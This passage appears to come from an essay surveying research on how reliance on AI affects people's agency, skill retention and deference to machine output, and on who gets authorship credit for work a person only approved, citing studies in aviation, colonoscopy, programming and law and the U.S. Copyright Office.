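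Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, so deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. Patients defer to doctors, who control their treatment and much of what they understand about their health. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but patients are disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patients consider their interests. Losing a skill does not have to matter either, since a sailor with GPS does not need to navigate by the stars. Delegation can also free people for things they value more. Valerie, one of Beacock and colleagues' participants, used the time AI saved her for two-hour lunches with coworkers.

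One objection is that people may be unable to tell whether the outcome suits them, as the high ratings for conversations with false beliefs suggest. Another is that the program may change the values they use to judge the outcome. If a chatbot gradually persuades someone to care less about a friendship, a cold message to that friend will fit her new values. Sharma and colleagues try to rule out such cases by requiring values to be authentic, but a transcript seldom shows where a value came from.

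Some actions also matter because of who performs them. An apology drafted by a machine may express exactly what the sender feels and still disappoint both the sender and the recipient. A defender of the outcome view can reply that writing the apology oneself is part of what the sender values. This seems right, but it means that reading the apology is not enough to judge whether delegating it was a good choice.

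If agency is a capacity, delegation can reduce it even while every result is satisfactory, because a person may become unable to do things differently if her wishes change. This standard is too strict if it covers every task, since nobody can keep the ability to do everything. It is more convincing if it covers a person's ability to notice that the results no longer suit her and to take the decision back. A client keeps that ability if her lawyer explains the options and waits for an answer. A lawyer who passes the whole case to a program may delegate just as willingly as the client, but she gives up the judgement her client hired her for.

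## What becomes of the skill needed to judge the output

A lawyer who has delegated a letter can take the task back only if she can still tell a good letter from a bad one. A reviewer without this ability has no sensitivity to errors. Lawyers acquire much of the ability by writing letters themselves. A lawyer who looks up the definition of rent while drafting the tenant's letter will probably remember it when she next reads a lease, but if a program writes the letter, nobody at the firm has to look anything up.

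Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. An experienced lawyer may forget what she once knew, and a trainee may never learn it. An office manager with no legal training can now use a machine to produce a legal letter, and may have to vouch for it even though she could not have written it herself. Researchers have studied all three situations, but with very different methods.

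### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is much older than drafting programs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system, but designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also can't automate everything, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. Operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

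Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

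The operator also needs knowledge to work out what has failed and what to do. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace this experience. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

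An operator must also know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly must decide with much less information. A lawyer with an approval queue has a similar disadvantage, although she can usually take time to read the file.

Monitoring, like taking over, is difficult. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a system that engineers installed because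 it makes better decisions than the operators do.

Her last irony is that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene and so get the least practice. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so they have to teach general strategies.

Bainbridge's claim about an impossible task is too strong for some kinds of work, because checking an answer, such as a date in a letter, can be much easier than finding it. The claim is more convincing for omissions and questions of judgement. Her article is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how quickly operators lose their skills.

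### From control rooms to generated text

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, apply this research to programs that produce text and code. They identify four ways such programs can make people less productive. People have to evaluate work instead of producing it. They take on new steps, such as writing prompts and adapting the output. Suggestions interrupt them. Automation also tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

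Much of their evidence comes from programmers. In one study they describe, by Vaithilingam and colleagues, programmers using the AI assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some took the wrong approach when debugging code they had not written. In another study, a programmer said of code they had generated instead of writing by hand, "I don't understand it as well as I feel like I would've." Programmers given many suggestions skimmed them for familiar keywords and structures.

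Simkute and colleagues focus mainly on lost time, and a programmer who struggles with unfamiliar code has not necessarily lost any skill. The studies tested early tools, and current models make far fewer mistakes. But by Bainbridge's reasoning, better models could worsen the loss of skill, because people get less practice finding mistakes when mistakes are rare.

### Experts who lose a skill

The most widely discussed evidence that experts can lose a skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of how well they do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI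 tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The nineteen doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of six points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

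This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors may have looked more quickly, and the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the instrument.

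Other results are also hard to interpret. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the original rate. This could mean the tool only partly made up for lost skill, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain the drop, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

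Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost the ability to see adenomas. They averaged 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they might recover quickly by paying more attention.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's main title, propose "skill reallocation" as another possibility. Doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may practise this skill less and concentrate on exposing the whole surface or deciding what to do about a growth. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the finding as a "signal", its label for results that rest on a single study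 or on a design open to other explanations.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

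| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain, but the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no lasting gain.

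The result for experienced doctors is reassuring but not conclusive, because its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. These doctors also found no more growths with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Research on pilots suggests that automation weakens some skills more than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Casner and colleagues in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cite another aviation study in which manual skills also declined. If the first pattern holds for lawyers, they might still write fluently but get worse at noticing what a case requires.

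### What office workers report

In a 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* adds that workers found tasks mentally easier with AI, left problem-solving to the system, and concentrated on jobs such as gathering and combining its responses.

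The survey measured how much effort people said they put in, and did not test what they could do without AI. People may also trust the AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The answers are consistent with Bainbridge's account of how skills fade, since people who think less about a problem get less practice at solving it, but the survey does not show that anyone's skills declined.

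### Beginners who never acquire it

An experiment can test learning more directly because researchers decide who gets help. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

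People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 and 67 percent. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. All of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

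The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a reviewer of machine-written code needs most. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how that group learned.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
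|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

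The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. The 12 in the first three averaged about 33 percent. Asking for explanations may therefore protect learning, but the groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned in about half an hour. They might have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. On the other hand, the assistant required people to write questions, which made some of them reread the task and think about it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write code without requiring questions.

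There is little evidence about longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the research and finds no study that connects, at any meaningful scale, how individuals use general-purpose assistants with what the same people can later do without AI. Researchers already collect such data from teaching software, which records each step a student takes.

Professional experience may not solve the problem either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* links incomplete checking of AI-generated code to a weaker understanding of it, and concludes that seniority does not reliably give developers the skills to work with AI. But it finds that shared team conventions can help people understand code they did not write. A law firm's standard clauses could help a reviewer in the same way, because an unusual clause would stand out.

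### Supervising work one could never have done

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, examine what happens when people direct a machine to do work beyond their own ability. They use Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which novices follow explicit rules and advanced beginners start to recognise patterns from experience. Competent performers choose a plan that tells them what matters in a situation. Proficient performers see what matters without working it out, but still think about how to respond. Experts usually know intuitively both what matters and how to respond, and a few go on to become masters who extend the field.

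A novice nurse checks vital signs against set limits, while an experienced nurse may notice a patient getting worse before the monitors show it. Rousse and Scapini compare developing this kind of expertise to climbing a ladder, and using generative AI to taking an elevator. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter use AI to write and produce a song in an afternoon. A friend asked whether she had learned anything. Rousse and Scapini think she had, because she learned to direct the tools and to tell when the lyrics expressed what she wanted.

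They call this kind of skill "orchestration expertise", which includes guiding the machine, judging its work and taking responsibility for the result. They also warn that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people have traditionally developed that judgement.

The song shows both the appeal and the limits of this view. The girl could judge the lyrics because she knew what she wanted to say, just as a diner can judge a meal without knowing how to cook it. The office manager can judge whether a letter about a lease sounds polite, but she can't tell that it doesn't address a clause she has never heard of. People can probably supervise work they couldn't do themselves when they can see its faults or test it. Otherwise, they need knowledge from somewhere else.

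Rousse and Scapini's argument is conceptual, and other researchers dispute the Dreyfus model. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, for instance, argues that it greatly underestimates how much experts analyse and search for solutions. A study by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin describe, gives some empirical support to the elevator comparison. It found that consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, which the researchers called an "exoskeleton", but lost this ability when the AI was taken away.

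### Which tasks the machine removes

Automation can also change how much expertise a job requires. In *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that the effect depends on whether the machine removes the easy tasks or the hard ones. Removing easy tasks raises the average expertise the remaining work requires. Fewer people qualify for the job, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. Removing hard tasks opens the job to more people and tends to lower wages.

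Suppose a job in a law firm consists of two tasks that take equal time. Sending standard notices needs one year of training, and advising on disputed charges needs seven. For simplicity, suppose employers require the average training for the two tasks. Of the 100 applicants in a town, 90 have at least one year of training, 40 have at least four, and 10 have at least seven.

| What software takes over | Training required | Applicants who qualify |
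|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 4 years | 40 |
| Standard notices | 7 years | 10 |
| Disputed charges | 1 year | 90 |

Software that writes standard notices can therefore make a lawyer's job more expert and an assistant's less so, because the notices may be the easy part of the lawyer's job but the hardest part of the assistant's. Autor and Thompson tested the theory on four decades of data about American occupations. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed less expert tasks, and the opposite happened where it had removed more expert ones.

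If a drafting program takes over standard notices, lawyers handle the disputes that remain, and the firm needs people with more expertise. Bainbridge noted that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. The example also leaves open how those ten applicants got their seven years of training. If they spent the first few years sending standard notices, the software has removed the work that would have trained their successors.

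### Where future reviewers come from

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) analyze this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* by comparing the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They expect the cost of automation to fall quickly as computing improves, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous because firms still have a reason to automate them.

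Suppose a program drafts a letter for $2, and an experienced lawyer needs an hour to check it. If the firm will spend up to $400 on the check and she charges $300 an hour, it can hire her. If such lawyers become scarce and charge $500, the check exceeds the firm's limit, even though the program hasn't changed. The firm may then send the letter unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues call the loss of training through junior work the "Missing Junior Loop". They describe how the stock of human experience, *S*, changes over time with the equation

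change in *S* = *δ* × *T*<sub>e</sub><sup>*γ*</sup> × (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *σT*<sub>sim</sub>)<sup>1 − *γ*</sup> − *dS*.

Here *T*<sub>e</sub> is time spent on education, *T*<sub>m</sub> is time on routine work, and *T*<sub>sim</sub> is time on simulated practice. Two parameters range from 0 to 1: *σ* measures how realistic the simulation is, and *γ* measures how much theory matters compared with practice. People learn at rate *δ* and lose experience at rate *d*.

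Experience levels off when people gain it as fast as they lose it. Suppose *γ* is 0.3, so that practice matters more than theory, and automation cuts routine work from eight hours a day to two. If nothing else changes, experience eventually falls to (2/8)<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 38 percent of its earlier level. People would need about 25 times as much education to make up for this. If they instead spend the six free hours on simulations with a realism of 0.5, their total practice is equivalent to five hours of routine work a day, and experience settles at about 72 percent of its earlier level.

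These numbers are illustrative, and Catalini and colleagues assume the form of the equation rather than estimating it from data. The equation implies that without practice, people stop learning anything new, however much they study. It also leaves out anything people learn by checking a machine's work. A trainee who compares ten drafts with ten leases may learn a good deal, and if so, the loss would be smaller.

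A firm that stops hiring trainees saves money immediately, but the shortage of experienced lawyers comes years later and affects other firms too. Similarly, Communications of the ACM reports the management researcher Matt Beane's view that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while junior ones lose the chance to learn by working with experts.

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse". When an expert corrects a machine's work, the correction can become training data that helps the machine replace her. This could eventually reduce the need for human reviewers, which would make a shortage less serious. They doubt that firms can safely rely on AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors.

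### Reasons to expect less harm

People have given up many skills without much regret. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. They also point out that earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation, while generative AI composes the answer. They consider it an open question whether this difference changes the effects.

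Losing a skill matters to a reviewer if she needs it to judge the result. A lawyer can forget how to lay out a formal letter without harming her clients, but if she forgets that a service charge can count as rent, she can no longer catch errors on that point.

AI can also teach. A trainee can ask a program why a clause matters, request ten practice leases with hidden problems, and get comments on every answer. The programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant for explanations learned about as much as those without AI. But people do not always learn to do a task by getting help with it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had the tool, but lost most of this advantage afterwards.

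Finally, jobs may be changing more slowly than the theories suggest. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks they did. Margondai and colleagues likewise find that the shift from producing work to checking it is clear in experiments but barely visible in labour-market data.

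These field results make it less likely that most workers had become reviewers of machine output by 2025. They are weaker evidence about firms that reorganise their work around AI, because the experiment gave the tool to individuals while their jobs and colleagues stayed largely the same. It also lasted only six months, too short to detect slower effects. A law firm that stopped hiring trainees, for example, would not run short of experienced lawyers for years.

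## When it is reasonable to defer to a machine

If experienced lawyers become scarce, more people will have to accept legal letters written by a machine without being able to check them. This can be reasonable. Clients already rely on lawyers whose work they can't check, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when such reliance is rational.

### Believing what one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. On this view, the client in our example can rationally believe that the lease allows an early exit if they have good reason to think the lawyer has good reason to believe it. The client doesn't need to have read the lease or be able to follow the lawyer's argument. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief).

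Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson who recognises someone as an expert should not make up their own mind. A client can tell a lawyer that a landlord once promised to waive a charge, but the lawyer has to judge whether the promise matters. The client may still refuse to defer if the lawyer has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for a colleague.

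Hardwig also holds that the client has no evidence about the lease, only evidence that the lawyer knows what she is talking about. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that the client depends on the lawyer but rejects this claim about evidence. Almassi's position seems closer to how people ordinarily reason, since a statement from someone who is usually right about leases is evidence of what the lease allows. Hardwig concedes that most of his conclusions would hold either way.

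### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The client may already have a view when the lawyer gives hers. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that the judgement of a recognised authority should replace the client's own reasons rather than be added to them, a view called pre-emption. It applies when the client conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone.

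The main argument for deferring comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, her client answers 70 correctly, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Lawyer right | Lawyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Client right | 63 | 7 |
| Client wrong | 27 | 3 |

A client who always follows the lawyer is right 90 times. Giving the lawyer's view extra weight, but still rejecting it in a random half of their disagreements, makes the client right only 80 times, because the lawyer is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements.

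Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that people need not choose at random when to reject an expert's view. It is better to follow the expert unless what she says is highly doubtful. If the client rejects the lawyer's view in five of the seven cases where she is wrong and in two of the 27 where she is right, the client scores 93. Lackey therefore treats experts as advisers and their word as evidence to weigh with everything else one knows.

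Zagzebski allows that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that a patient can recognise the claim as outrageous only by weighing it against other knowledge, which pre-emption rules out. She adds that people who have set aside all other evidence are left with very little if they later lose faith in the authority. A law firm that dropped its drafting program after ten years of approving the letters it drafted might be in this position.

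Lackey seems right about people who have some relevant knowledge. Pre-emption is more plausible for someone who has none, or whose doubts are no better than chance at identifying errors.

The lawyer's position differs from her client's, because other people rely on her to have thought about the question. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on what a competent colleague has just told her. The specialist may know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey thinks she should not assert it as an expert. A lawyer who signs a letter she hasn't read is in the same position, even if the letter is correct. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, also defends thinking for oneself as a suitable ideal for experts.

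### When the expert is a machine

Zagzebski mentions that even a GPS can be authoritative, since what matters is whether people reach the right answer more often with it than on their own. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has developed a similar idea about AI, which he calls "artificial epistemic authorities". If authority means being better placed to provide reliable information, a machine could have it without having beliefs.

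A track record is the strongest reason to defer to a machine, but overall accuracy can hide poor performance on some kinds of cases. Suppose a drafting program gets 97 percent of ordinary leases right but only 60 percent of leases with a disputed payment. If one lease in 20 has such a dispute, the program's overall accuracy is still about 95 percent. A lawyer has good reason to trust it with an ordinary lease, but little reason to do so with one that has a disputed payment.

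Some philosophers think reliability isn't enough. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. They hold that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a different critic, arguing that AI does not have to be an expert to be a source of authority and trust.

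For a lawyer deciding whether to defer to a program with a good record, understanding matters most in unusual cases, where past accuracy is a poor guide and someone has to know why a rule exists to decide whether it applies. It adds less where the program has already handled thousands of similar cases correctly.

Human experts can also be held accountable for what they say. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, with a title asking why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises the related problem that most theories of how scientists rely on each other require trust between accountable people, and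 opaque AI does not fit them.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take the strictest position. They argue that machines cannot make claims, because making a claim commits the speaker to defending it and a machine cannot be responsible for anything. They compare a machine's output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" when it sees something red. The squawk gives others a reason to believe that the object is red only if a person vouches for the parrot.

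Sparrow and Flenady's view is less restrictive than it sounds, because they accept that a person of sound judgement can vouch for a machine after watching it work reliably for some time, without knowing how it works. A defender of Hauswald could reply that the evidence is then the machine's reliability, and that vouching only tells other people about it. But unlike a record of reliability, vouching also gives the client somebody who has to respond if the record turns out to be worse than promised.

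Correlated errors are another difficulty. In the earlier table, the lawyer and client agreed on 66 questions and were right about 63 of them, or 95 percent, so their agreement was reassuring. Suppose instead that a program is right on 90 of 100 questions and a reviewer on 70, and that the reviewer gets wrong every question the program gets wrong. They agree on 80 questions and are right about 70 of those, or 87.5 percent. On the other 20, the reviewer is always wrong. Her agreement is no reason for extra confidence, because the program alone is right 90 percent of the time.

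Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tries to turn the weighing view into a rule for machines. Users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations. In the lawyer's case, these would arise if the lease came from a country the program was never tested on, the program was known to mishandle disputed payments, a comparably reliable colleague disagreed, or the client had phoned with information the program didn't have.

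The rule is sensible but hard for the user to follow. The lawyer can act on the phone call only if she remembers it while reading the letter and sees that it matters. Lange hopes that watching for such exceptions will keep experts' skills from fading, but Bainbridge's operators also had to watch for exceptions, and they lost practice because exceptions were rare.

### The arithmetic of overriding

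Whether a reviewer should override a machine at all depends on how many errors she repairs and how many she introduces. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that she catches, and *r* the share of those she puts right. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Accuracy after her review is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h* × *r* − *a* × *f*,

so review improves accuracy only if

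(1 − *a*) × *h* × *r* > *a* × *f*.

Suppose the lawyer catches 60 percent of faulty letters and correctly repairs 80 percent of those.

| Machine's accuracy | Faulty letters repaired per 1,000 | Share of sound letters she can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 12% |
| 95% | 24 | about 2.5% |
| 99% | about 5 | about 0.5% |

A lawyer who rejects a sound letter doesn't always spoil it, because she may write another sound one. Suppose she rejects 10 percent of sound letters and replaces a fifth of those with wrong ones, so that *f*, the share of sound letters she spoils, is 2 percent. If the program is 95 percent accurate, she repairs 24 letters in 1,000 and spoils 19, which raises accuracy to 95.5 percent. If the program is 99 percent accurate, she repairs 5 and spoils 20, so accuracy falls to about 97.5 percent even though her skill is the same.

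The formula also shows how Raz and Lackey differ. On yes-or-no questions, someone who overrides at random has an *h* equal to their *f*, and can improve on the machine's answers only if it is wrong more than half the time. Lackey's policy works if *h* is much larger than *f*, which requires the sensitivity to errors discussed earlier.

Counting all errors equally can make review look worse than it is. If each error the lawyer repairs would have cost the client five times as much as each one she introduces, review helps even when the program is 99 percent accurate, provided she spoils no more than 2.4 percent of sound letters. On the disputed leases, where the program is right only 60 percent of the time, review helps unless she spoils more than 32 percent of the sound letters. She would therefore do better to defer on ordinary leases and read the disputed ones closely than to treat them all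 alike.

### People and machines compared

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

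Combining people with an AI brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In a study of bird pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. The people who knew more about birds were presumably also better at telling when to ignore the AI.

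The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between options and gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text. The gain was not distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In most decision tasks, the AI gave a complete answer and the person could only keep or change it, whereas creation tasks let the person and the AI do different parts of the work.

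The experiments mostly predate capable chatbots, but later studies have found broadly similar results. Based on the shares reported for Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets, discussed earlier, people were right in about 69 percent of cases on their own and about 73 or 74 percent after seeing the AI's advice, still below the AI's 77 percent.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases about how to treat and manage patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on its answers, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points either way.

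*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested three language models and 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. Participants who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than those who used any source they liked. Many who consulted the models left out important details or failed to pick up a correct suggestion.

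This last result shows a limit of the override formula, which assumes that the machine gives the same answer whoever is asking. Participants who described the scenario badly made the machine less accurate before they could override it. A better model might ask for the missing details. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger than those in any of these studies, which leaves a reviewer less room to help. The old average is therefore more likely to overstate the benefit of human review than to understate it, at least where people judge complete answers.

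### Questions that accuracy does not settle

All of these comparisons require a question with a right answer. Somebody can check whether a lease requires six months' notice, but whether the client ought to leave the workshop depends partly on what the client wants.

Suppose a program correctly estimates an 80 percent chance that the notice is valid. Leaving would save the client $20,000 if the notice is valid and cost $50,000 if it isn't, so the expected gain is $6,000. A client with savings might take the risk, while one whose business would not survive the loss might reasonably stay. A more accurate program could improve the estimate, but it would not show that either client was wrong.

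Hardwig limited his argument for deference to matters for which there is evidence. Lackey quotes a related point from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, that we have no independent check for moral expertise like those we have for other kinds of expertise. Deference to a machine rests mainly on its track record, which nobody can compile on moral questions without such a check.

Many people conclude that questions of value or aim should stay with people. One reason is the missing track record, but another would remain even if somebody found a way to measure moral accuracy. The client has a right to decide about the workshop, even badly, because it is the client's business and money. Sparrow and Flenady give a public example. If police use a program's output to justify arrests in a minority community with a history of heavy policing, experts can testify that the program works reliably, but whether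 to keep using it also depends on what the police are for.

People often misjudge values in predictable ways, which is a difficulty for this view. In an example Lackey discusses, someone who knows they are bad at recognising sexism may do better to trust a perceptive colleague than their own reflection, which may have the same bias. Zagzebski defends taking moral beliefs on authority, although she thinks that moral understanding cannot come from testimony. A person could therefore have reason to follow good moral advice from a machine, but would still need to work out why it was good. It would also be hard to show that the machine deserved this trust, since people who disagree about values will disagree about its record.

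Some questions about values are also factual. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68 percent of the time. If a program did better, ignoring it would be hard to justify. Some patients, though, would still want a relative to decide even if they knew the relative was more likely to guess wrong.

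Leaving value judgments to people also leaves open which people make them. For example, a law firm's client may believe that a letter drafted by the firm's program recommends staying in a rented property because of something in the lease, when a partner has told the program to avoid disputes with landlords.

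## Credit and blame for work a person only approved

If that client stays in the property and loses money, the lawyer who approved the letter may be held responsible for it, even though a program wrote it and a partner shaped its advice. But in the United States, approving the letter would not make her its author.

### Why a prompt does not make an author

Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The U.S. Copyright Office applied this principle to AI-generated work in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) and concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them.

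The Office tested this with a prompt for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The program produced the cat but left out the detailed wood included in the prompt. It also determined the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture.

Rewriting a prompt many times does not strengthen a user's claim to copyright, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. The Copyright Office compares repeated prompting to rolling dice again. However many attempts the user makes, the result reflects her "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

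Some commenters on the Copyright Office's plans argued that a user becomes the author by adopting a result she likes. The theory goes back to a 1951 American case about engravings of old paintings. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, the copyist could adopt the accidental change and copyright it. The law professor Daniel Gervais objected that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery is not its author. The Office agreed that adoption alone isn't enough. The two examples differ because the copyist was already making the work when the accident happened.

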